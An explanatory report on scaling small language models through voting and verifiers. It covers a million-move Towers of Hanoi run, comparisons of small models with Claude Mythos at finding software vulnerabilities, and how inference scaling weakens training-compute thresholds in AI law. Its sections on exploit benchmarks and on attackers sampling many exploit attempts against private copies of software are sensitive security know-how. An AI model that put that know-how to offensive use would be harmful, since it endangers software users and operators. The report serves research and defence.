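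Models may have little diversity on some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, where users might hope that averaging would cancel mistakes. For a typical model, 30 estimates of the same quantity were worth about 1.1 independent ones. In the main comparison, none of 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

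With a verifier, a pool can benefit from a model that is usually wrong, as long as it is sometimes right when the others fail. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) builds a system on this principle, using five small downloadable models from different developers. In each round, every model writes a candidate program, and the system runs all five, scores them, and keeps the best. It also shows the models recent failed programs and their error messages, so that they can avoid one another's mistakes. A weak model adds one call and one test per round, and it can't outvote a model with a better program.

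## Voting on every step: a million-move puzzle solved by a small model

Voting added little in the pools that Chen and Kohli studied, where several models often chose the same wrong answer. It can do far more on a long task made of easy steps, because the most common answer at each step is nearly always right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at each step to solve a puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

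The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, starts on the first of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets s moves in a row right with probability p^s. A model with a 1% error rate has a 53% chance of finishing a six-disk puzzle, about one chance in 29,000 with ten disks, and practically no chance with twenty. To finish the twenty-disk puzzle half the time, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. As *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026)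 points out, each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so errors compound quickly.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had seen this kind of collapse earlier in 2025. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading reasoning models usually solved puzzles of up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers evidence that an accumulation of small errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. The test used ten disks numbered in random order, so that language models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell with the number of moves, much as a model of small random errors predicts.

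The point of collapse also depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi tasks on its own and 91% as part of a system that used a formal planning language.

### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. It never has to read a long record of its earlier moves. Such records tend to make models less reliable.

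This isn't enough by itself, because GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, which would still produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore queries the model several times for each move and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and samples another.

To see what the vote achieves, suppose that only two answers compete, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w + k) × p^w. Whatever w is, the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its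 mirror image. These are therefore the odds that the correct answer wins, and the chance of an error after voting is

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

When p is 0.99, the odds that the winning move is correct are 99^k to 1. A lead of three votes gives about one error in 970,000 moves, so the twenty-disk puzzle has about a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four gives about one error in 96 million moves, which raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99%.

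Each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, to complete s moves with probability t, the lead has to be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

which grows with the logarithm of s. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 quintillion moves. For a 95% chance of success with p at 0.99, the lead would have to rise only from four votes to eleven, although nobody could pay for that many calls.

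The same mathematics shows why short calls are cheaper. If the model wrote 100 moves per call and the system voted on the whole batch, fewer votes would match and the cost would roughly double. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost would be about 17,000 times as high, even if the model's accuracy didn't fall as its answers grew longer.

### Which model is cheapest

A less accurate model needs a larger lead and also takes longer to build one. For a 95% chance of finishing the twenty-disk puzzle, the formulas give:

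| Accuracy on one move | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |

The model with the lowest price per token may therefore be expensive to use. Meyerson and colleagues tested a range of models on random moves before the full run. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost and saved thousands of dollars. Reasoning models with still higher prices would have cost more even if they had never made an error, because the puzzle has so many moves.

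GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable model, was the cheapest option overall. The team used GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the downloadable models, which mattered for a run of over three million calls. With three calls per move, every 100 tokens of output per call would add about $63 to the cost of the run with GPT-OSS-20B and $940 with Kimi K2, the most expensive downloadable model tested.

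### The moves that nearly went wrong

The full run used a lead of three votes and finished with no errors. Voting settled most moves after three answers, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round.

Errors were more common in long answers. In the first two rounds, the team allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens to study how length affected accuracy. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and concluded that three moves were legal, although its instructions specified that there would be only one. It kept trying to reconcile the two until it reached the token limit.

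The team also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had been equally hard, there should have been at most one or two. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Cutting answers off at 750 tokens and rejecting badly formatted ones removed some of these double errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

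The discard rule didn't help with the hardest move, number 10,241, which took 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of the third peg and had to go to the middle one. In some answers, the model misread the list of disks, took disk 14 at the bottom of the third peg for the top one, and moved disk 13 there. These answers were short and well formatted, and their positions contained all twenty disks, so they passed. But they put disk 13 in two different places in the stack, which split the votes for the wrong move. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the team drew extra votes afterwards.

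A small trial run would probably not have found this move. The team had tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. That suggests most errors were random, but the sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle.

### When the wrong answer is more common

As with whole problems, voting lowers accuracy on any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and one such step is enough to make a task of any length fail. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the correct answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

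In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides on a row with one empty cell. It needs only (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With n at 12 or more, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, got a few moves wrong more than half the time, although it was almost always right on the rest. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, its error rate was at most 8% on every move.

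Their alternative, also called LEAD, accepts a move immediately if a batch of independent answers all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then settles the disputed move by a vote among the rest. This helps because a move can be easier to get right from an earlier position. With n at 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

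| Model | n | Moves | Solved by voting on single moves | Solved by LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The method that had solved a million-move puzzle thus failed on puzzles of about two hundred moves. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 224 moves and none with 255, so length wasn't the main problem. It failed when a puzzle contained a position it misread. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that mixing models could help.

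LEAD can also make mistakes, and it uses more tokens than voting. For o4-mini with n at 13, it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. For GPT-5.2 with n at 17, the initial answers so often shared the same mistake that the team had to raise the number of initial answers from 17 to 70, which brought token use to 43.5 million.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAKER because the voting system had no discard rule. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that such a rule would catch such consistent errors, but their examples suggest it might. In o4-mini's typical mistake, the new position was missing a red checker, and in GPT-5.2's it had an extra blue one. MAKER's format check for the Towers of Hanoi requires each of the twenty disks to appear exactly once, and a similar count of checkers would have rejected these positions. Correct answers would then have faced much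 less competition in the vote.

### A vote in place of a verifier

Such a count is a simple external verifier. For the Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of code could have served as a fuller one by rejecting any illegal move, including the wrong answers at move 10,241. MAKER relied on votes instead, so its success depended on the correct answer being the most common one at every move. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a deterministic check.

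A short program can also solve the whole puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier work in which models that failed to write out all the moves could write a function that produced them. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say that they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps. They supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. This gave the models only modest help, because they usually suggest that strategy themselves when not given one. Supplying the plan would help far more in research or software design, where finding it is often most of the work.

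The experiment therefore shows that a small model can follow simple instructions for as long as a user pays for votes. It is weaker evidence that a small model can match a frontier model in general. The reasoning models in the Apple tests had to write their solutions in one go. A stronger model with the same voting system could presumably have finished the puzzle too, at a higher price.

Each move also had exactly one right answer, which suits voting. For steps with many acceptable answers, Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which are equivalent, but that model's mistakes would affect every vote count.

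### Letting models find the steps

In a first attempt to have the model divide the task itself, Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication problems. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the proposals and on the combined results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a mild test of finding the steps, because a model can recall well-known methods for multiplication. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's announcement of MAKER, describes the system as carrying out a known plan and leaves planning and idea generation for later work.

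Other 2026 research approaches the problem differently. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that hand parts of a task to new copies of themselves, so the agents learn how to divide work. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) is a pilot study of how finely to divide a real business task, working out value-added tax. Its four versions range from one worker for the whole job to one for each subtask, but people chose the divisions in advance.

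In mathematics, models already divide research problems themselves, though not into the smallest possible steps. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a multi-agent system, instructs the model to produce a short list of meaningful subproblems and avoid "tiny bookkeeping steps". Separate attempts at a subproblem of that size are unlikely to produce identical answers, so a vote like MAKER's would rarely produce a winner.

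*Choir* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into formal proofs, uses checks instead of voting. An agent that has attempted a proof can propose splitting it into smaller proofs, which then become tasks for other agents. Every contribution must pass automatic checks and then a review of its mathematics and any proposed split. If a contribution fails, the coordinator can reissue the task and keep any useful partial results.

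## Finding software vulnerabilities: small models and Claude Mythos

Searching a program for security flaws can also be split into many small tasks, because a model can examine one file or function at a time. Nearly all of these files and functions have no flaws, so a model that finds every real flaw may still be useless if it also reports flaws in sound code.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted defenders to secure important software before similar models became widely available. Critics replied that much cheaper models could already find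 the same flaws. Anthropic has since released newer Mythos models, but most of the public comparisons used the Preview.

Most of these comparisons include two flaws from the announcement. One is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, whose file-sharing service copied data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. This is a buffer overflow, one of the most familiar kinds of flaw, and it could give an attacker full control of the machine. The other is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a similar system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It is much subtler because it combines two mistakes and depends on how the computer compares very large numbers.

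### Crashes as a verifier

Anthropic's search system was simple. Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to test suspected flaws. A final copy reviewed the reports.

For many suspected flaws, the system had an excellent verifier in AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops it when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If a model supplies an input that makes the tool stop the program, the memory error is real, even if the model's explanation is wrong. Carlini and colleagues had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

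A crash test can confirm a flaw only if it runs an input that triggers the flaw, and a model that correctly suspects a flaw may be unable to construct that input.

An input that crashes a program may have triggered a different bug from the intended one. CyberGym, a benchmark covered in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), therefore requires the input to crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This check works only for known flaws. A function may also crash when a model tests it alone, with data that an attacker could never pass to it in the full program.

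Crash tests can't confirm logic flaws. If a login page admits a user without a password, the program still runs normally and accesses no forbidden memory. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for such flaws. Confirming one requires knowing what the program should block, which its developers may never have written down.

### Eight cheaper models and one function

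The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving eight cheaper models the faulty FreeBSD function and telling them that it handled data from the network. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

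The same models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and the other six missed essential steps. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw accurately, called the OpenBSD code robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested six models three times each on both the vulnerable and repaired versions. Every model flagged the vulnerable version every time, but 12 of the 18 answers on the repaired version were wrong. Only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired version every time. Qwen3 32B cleared it twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never did.

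The perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence of skill, since a model that called every function vulnerable would also achieve it. Voting would not have solved the problem, because a majority of the six models would usually have reported the flaw. Three of them made this mistake on every run. The models most often gave the same reason, that the length of the data could be negative, which is impossible for the type of number the code uses.

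### When almost every function is sound

False alarms matter because real flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 10 contain a real flaw, and a model detects all 10 but also flags 20% of the sound functions. That produces 19,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to check them all.

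By the odds formula used for unit tests, half of the alarms would be real only if the model flagged at most about one sound function in 10,000. A second check can help a lot. If it kept all the real flaws and removed 99% of the false alarms, about 200 false alarms would remain, and about one alarm in 21 would be real. But a second check by the same model may repeat the first check's mistakes instead of catching them.

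The 20% is only an illustration. Repaired functions are an unusually hard test because they look almost the same as vulnerable ones, so the error rate in Fort's test probably overstates how often these models would flag ordinary code. Newer models still have this problem, though. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. One agent picked out code statements that might be faulty and a second investigated each of them. Both could search the rest of the project but not run it. The models confirmed a flaw in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions. Some of these functions may have contained other real flaws, which the study would have counted as false alarms.

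Agents that search a whole application do better than one in 2,000, because they choose what to report. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* describes a 2025 test on 11 large Python applications. Security researchers reviewed more than 400 reports and found that only 14% of those from Claude Code and 18% of those from Codex were real. Mythos seems far more reliable. Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, cites company figures showing that people had checked 1,752 of about 23,000 findings and confirmed 90.6% of those they checked. The unchecked findings may be less reliable.

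### Did isolating the function do the hard part?

The main objection to AISLE's test is that someone had already found the right function among thousands and, for OpenBSD, had hinted at the cause by telling the models to consider how large numbers wrap around. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a good system narrows the search before it calls the model, as Anthropic's does by ranking files and assigning one to each copy of the model.

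This answer is fair for the function but not for the hint. A system can automatically isolate every function in a program, as long as it counts the false alarms from all of them. Hints about particular flaws would raise more false alarms, because the system would have to try many of them on every function.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolation helps. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or only the faulty function, without describing the flaw, and ran each test eight times. Three of the five (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were public frontier models. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 whole-file runs. Given only the FreeBSD function, all three frontier models recognised the problem every time. The OpenBSD function remained difficult, and Opus 4.6 explained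 the flaw completely in only one of eight runs. Semgrep graded strictly, and no answer on FreeBSD earned full marks, even when the model saw only the faulty function.

A better system can close much of this gap. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but had the model divide it into sections and a separate agent examine each one. With this setup, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, whereas it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it three times. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, as well as one in Botan, a cryptography library, but only came close on flaws in two other projects.

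Vidoc, which also sells security tools, used two of the best public models of the time, so its result is weak evidence about small models. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms the other sections produced. Scanning a file cost up to $30. At that price, scanning the FreeBSD kernel's roughly 35,000 files could cost about a million dollars, so the choice of files still matters.

### Scanning without being told where to look

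AISLE's follow-up was a better test of small models. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file through three stages without ever running the program. A cheap model summarises the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Fort first tested the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three models had also taken the earlier test on the function alone:

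| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: repair recognised | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: repair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b no longer raised a false alarm about this flaw, but both GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 32B now sometimes missed the flaw when it was present. The test did not count false alarms about other parts of the file.

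Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, over the whole FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-confidence findings with help from coding assistants, and several were real bugs. The FreeBSD maintainer responsible for the code confirmed one, and another was a memory error about 26 years old. This and several other experiments cost less than $100 in total. A small model can therefore find new bugs without being told where to look, but the results do not show how many bugs it missed, and they do not include a rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw.

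*System Over Model, Tested*, by the security blogger clearbluejar, repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner flagged 157 possible bugs and kept 30. Only one of the 30 was real, and it wasn't the one Mythos had found. That miss was bad luck, since Gemma found Mythos's bug in all 17 repeat scans of the file. The false alarms were a more lasting problem than the miss.

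clearbluejar added a stage in which the model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the suspected code. This cut the 30 findings to five. In separate tests, the stage kept the Mythos flaw all five times. But clearbluejar designed it after seeing the mistakes it had to correct, so it may work less well on other software.

### Larger open models and AISLE's record

In August 2026, APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an account by Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. Provos built a system in which one agent directs others through an investigation and requires them to confirm suspicions by running code. The system found previously unreported bugs in four widely used projects. GLM 5.1, a model that anyone can download, found an 18-year-old memory flaw in one of these projects and wrote the test that confirmed it.

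GLM 5.1 is an open model, but it is not small, and Provos ran it on its developer's servers. A smaller Qwen model could not operate the system. An investigation cost about $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GLM 5.1. Provos's OpenBSD case was also less autonomous than Anthropic's. Sonnet identified the flaw when Provos pointed the system at the old code, but Opus needed his guidance to confirm it by running the program.

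AISLE also has a strong public record. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 AISLE finds in the public catalogue of flaws, including 20 of the 23 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed over three releases. AISLE and Anthropic had three each in FreeBSD. Only one of five Mythos reports on curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, was a real security flaw, and it was minor. By late August, AISLE had found six of the ten further curl flaws awaiting publication, so there were still flaws for Mythos to find.

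This record shows that a specialised company can compete with Anthropic at finding vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence about small models, because AISLE uses a range of models, sometimes including Anthropic's, and its full system is private. Each company's credits also depend on where it looked and how much it spent.

### Comparisons within one system

Comparing models fairly requires keeping the surrounding system the same. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) comes closest to this. It tests 24 combinations of model and agent software with the same scanning process on a real web service whose flaws were not public. Some cheaper models found about as much as the frontier models at a tenth of the cost, though the frontier models made few false reports.

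Better instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect helped weaker models most. They raised the severity-weighted number of flaws found by 86% for Gemma 4 31B but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. These gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so they don't show that Gemma caught up. The models also complemented one another. The most productive combination found 60.4% of the 265 confirmed flaws over two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model. The study did not include Mythos.

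Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested Mythos and other models on 144 known cases of a logic flaw that lets users reach records they shouldn't see. A crash test can't confirm this kind of flaw. Mythos found only 20 cases (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. GLM 5.2, an open model, did slightly better on both measures, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest model at 17 cents a run, found 6.7%.

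These results are weaker evidence against Mythos than they appear. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaws at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method. The software around a model can greatly affect how many flaws it finds. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many in its best setup as in its worst.

In Anthropic's own comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the resulting crashes by severity. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos produced 595. Mythos also reached the most severe category, full control of the program, on ten targets, which neither older model did on any target.

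### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The gap is much wider for exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the ability to write them concerned Anthropic most. Given flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, Mythos wrote a working exploit 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

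None of the replications with cheaper models tested this. Vidoc did not try to build an exploit. Fort asked models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they reasoned well about the basic approach. None suggested Mythos's way around the main obstacle. Some proposed alternatives, but Fort did not test them. He accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws.

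Mythos also led in tests by others. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 known flaws, Mythos succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos outperformed earlier frontier models in hacking puzzles and in attacks on simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version completed one of these networks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. These tests measure attacking ability, not how well small models find flaws in source code.

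Skill at writing exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious. Epoch AI considers Mythos a large advance in exploitation. It is unsure how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which would save reviewers a lot of time.

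## Training-compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to identify powerful AI models. Extra safety requirements apply to a model or its developer if training used more than a set number of FLOP, called a *compute threshold*. Legislators chose this measure because ability has tended to rise with training compute and because few companies can afford the largest training runs. Repeated sampling weakens the link between training compute and ability, since it can improve a model's results without further training.

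### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can also argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include test results, the number of users and the tools the model has access to. A proof checker or a test suite is arguably such a tool, so the Commission may already be able to designate a small model that becomes dangerous with a verifier. But it would have to find that model itself, whereas the provider of a model above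 the threshold has to notify the Commission.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. The law also has a revenue test. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties.

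New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The EU, California and New York definitions count the compute used to make a model but not the compute used to answer users. Running a model ten thousand times on a problem therefore does not bring it closer to the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found the same omission in the UK's emerging code of practice and in a now-revoked US executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

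Some inference before release counts towards the threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The attempts are inference, but they are also part of training. Recital 111 of the EU Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Verified sampling by a developer can therefore count when the model learns from it, but sampling by users never counts.

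### The EU threshold after the 2026 amendments

The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, did not change the threshold either. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and amends Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act, but not Article 51, which contains the threshold. The Commission can still change the threshold without a new law. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more.

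In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but as training becomes more efficient, a higher threshold would also miss more of the capable models.

### How inference can carry a model past the threshold

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates from earlier research that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much training compute. For rough calculations, Ord uses a value within that range:

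effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be well below both the EU and California thresholds, but it would perform like a model above both.

Results from the theorem provers can be used to check the exponent. Pythagoras-Prover-4B needed 64 times as many attempts to match a sibling with eight times as many parameters. If both models trained on the same amount of text, 64 times the inference compute had the same effect as eight times the training compute, which gives an exponent of 0.5. For the two Goedel provers, 32 times the attempts had the same effect as four times the parameters, which gives an exponent of 0.4 under the same assumption. With these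 exponents, the model in Ord's example would perform like one trained with 10^26 or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Both figures are still above the EU's threshold but no longer above California's. These results come from high-school competition problems with a nearly perfect verifier, which are about the most favourable conditions for replacing training with inference.

Ansari describes two other critiques. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more inference than would normally be optimal. A law can try to count the compute behind the first three, as California's does for fine-tuning, but the fourth requires no extra training. Hooker (2024) argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, so setting a fixed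 threshold would be short-sighted even without repeated sampling.

Ord also gives the main reason for caution about the argument. Many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Majority voting and sampling with incomplete tests both plateau in this way. Ord expected developers to find ways to use more inference before reaching a plateau, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

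### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the threshold as a first filter for picking out the few models that deserve closer examination. On this view, it must be easy to apply and rarely miss a dangerous model, but it doesn't have to measure danger accurately.

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. Erben and colleagues describe one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's parameters. The second method counts six FLOP per parameter for each training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Complex architectures make the calculation harder, and the law firm Cravath (2026) notes that a model trained on images and audio as well as text can need more operations than one trained on text alone.

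Before training a model, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will take. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring developers to notify regulators when they commit the resources, which would warn regulators before there is a finished model to test.

The inference argument does not remove these advantages. Regulators can still use a threshold to identify the largest models early, even if it misses smaller ones that become powerful with a verifier. How serious those misses are depends on the danger in question.

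### Which dangers have a verifier

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026), a set of proposals for governments, concentrates on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The four differ greatly in how easily someone could check a model's attempts.

Verified sampling weakens a training-compute threshold most in cyber operations. An attacker can privately run a copy of the target software, try thousands of attacks and see which ones work. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than Mythos in Anthropic's Firefox test but still produced two working exploits, which an attacker could keep while discarding the failures. More attempts might not have produced many others, since both successes may have come from unusually easy flaws. An attack on a live network is also harder to repeat, because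 each failure may alert the defenders and change the conditions for the next attempt.

External verification works for only some parts of automated research. If the task is to make a small model train faster, a short training run can score each proposal without human judgement. But that run takes far more compute than a unit test, which favours a stronger model. Decisions about which research questions matter cannot be checked automatically.

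For biological weapons, the decisive check is a laboratory experiment, which takes time, skill and materials. A weak model could produce thousands of proposals that its user had no practical way to test. Software can score some biological designs, but the scores are only predictions, and the highest-scoring designs may not work. A training-compute threshold therefore remains more useful here than in fields where answers are easy to check, as long as large models remain much better than small ones at giving correct advice the first time.

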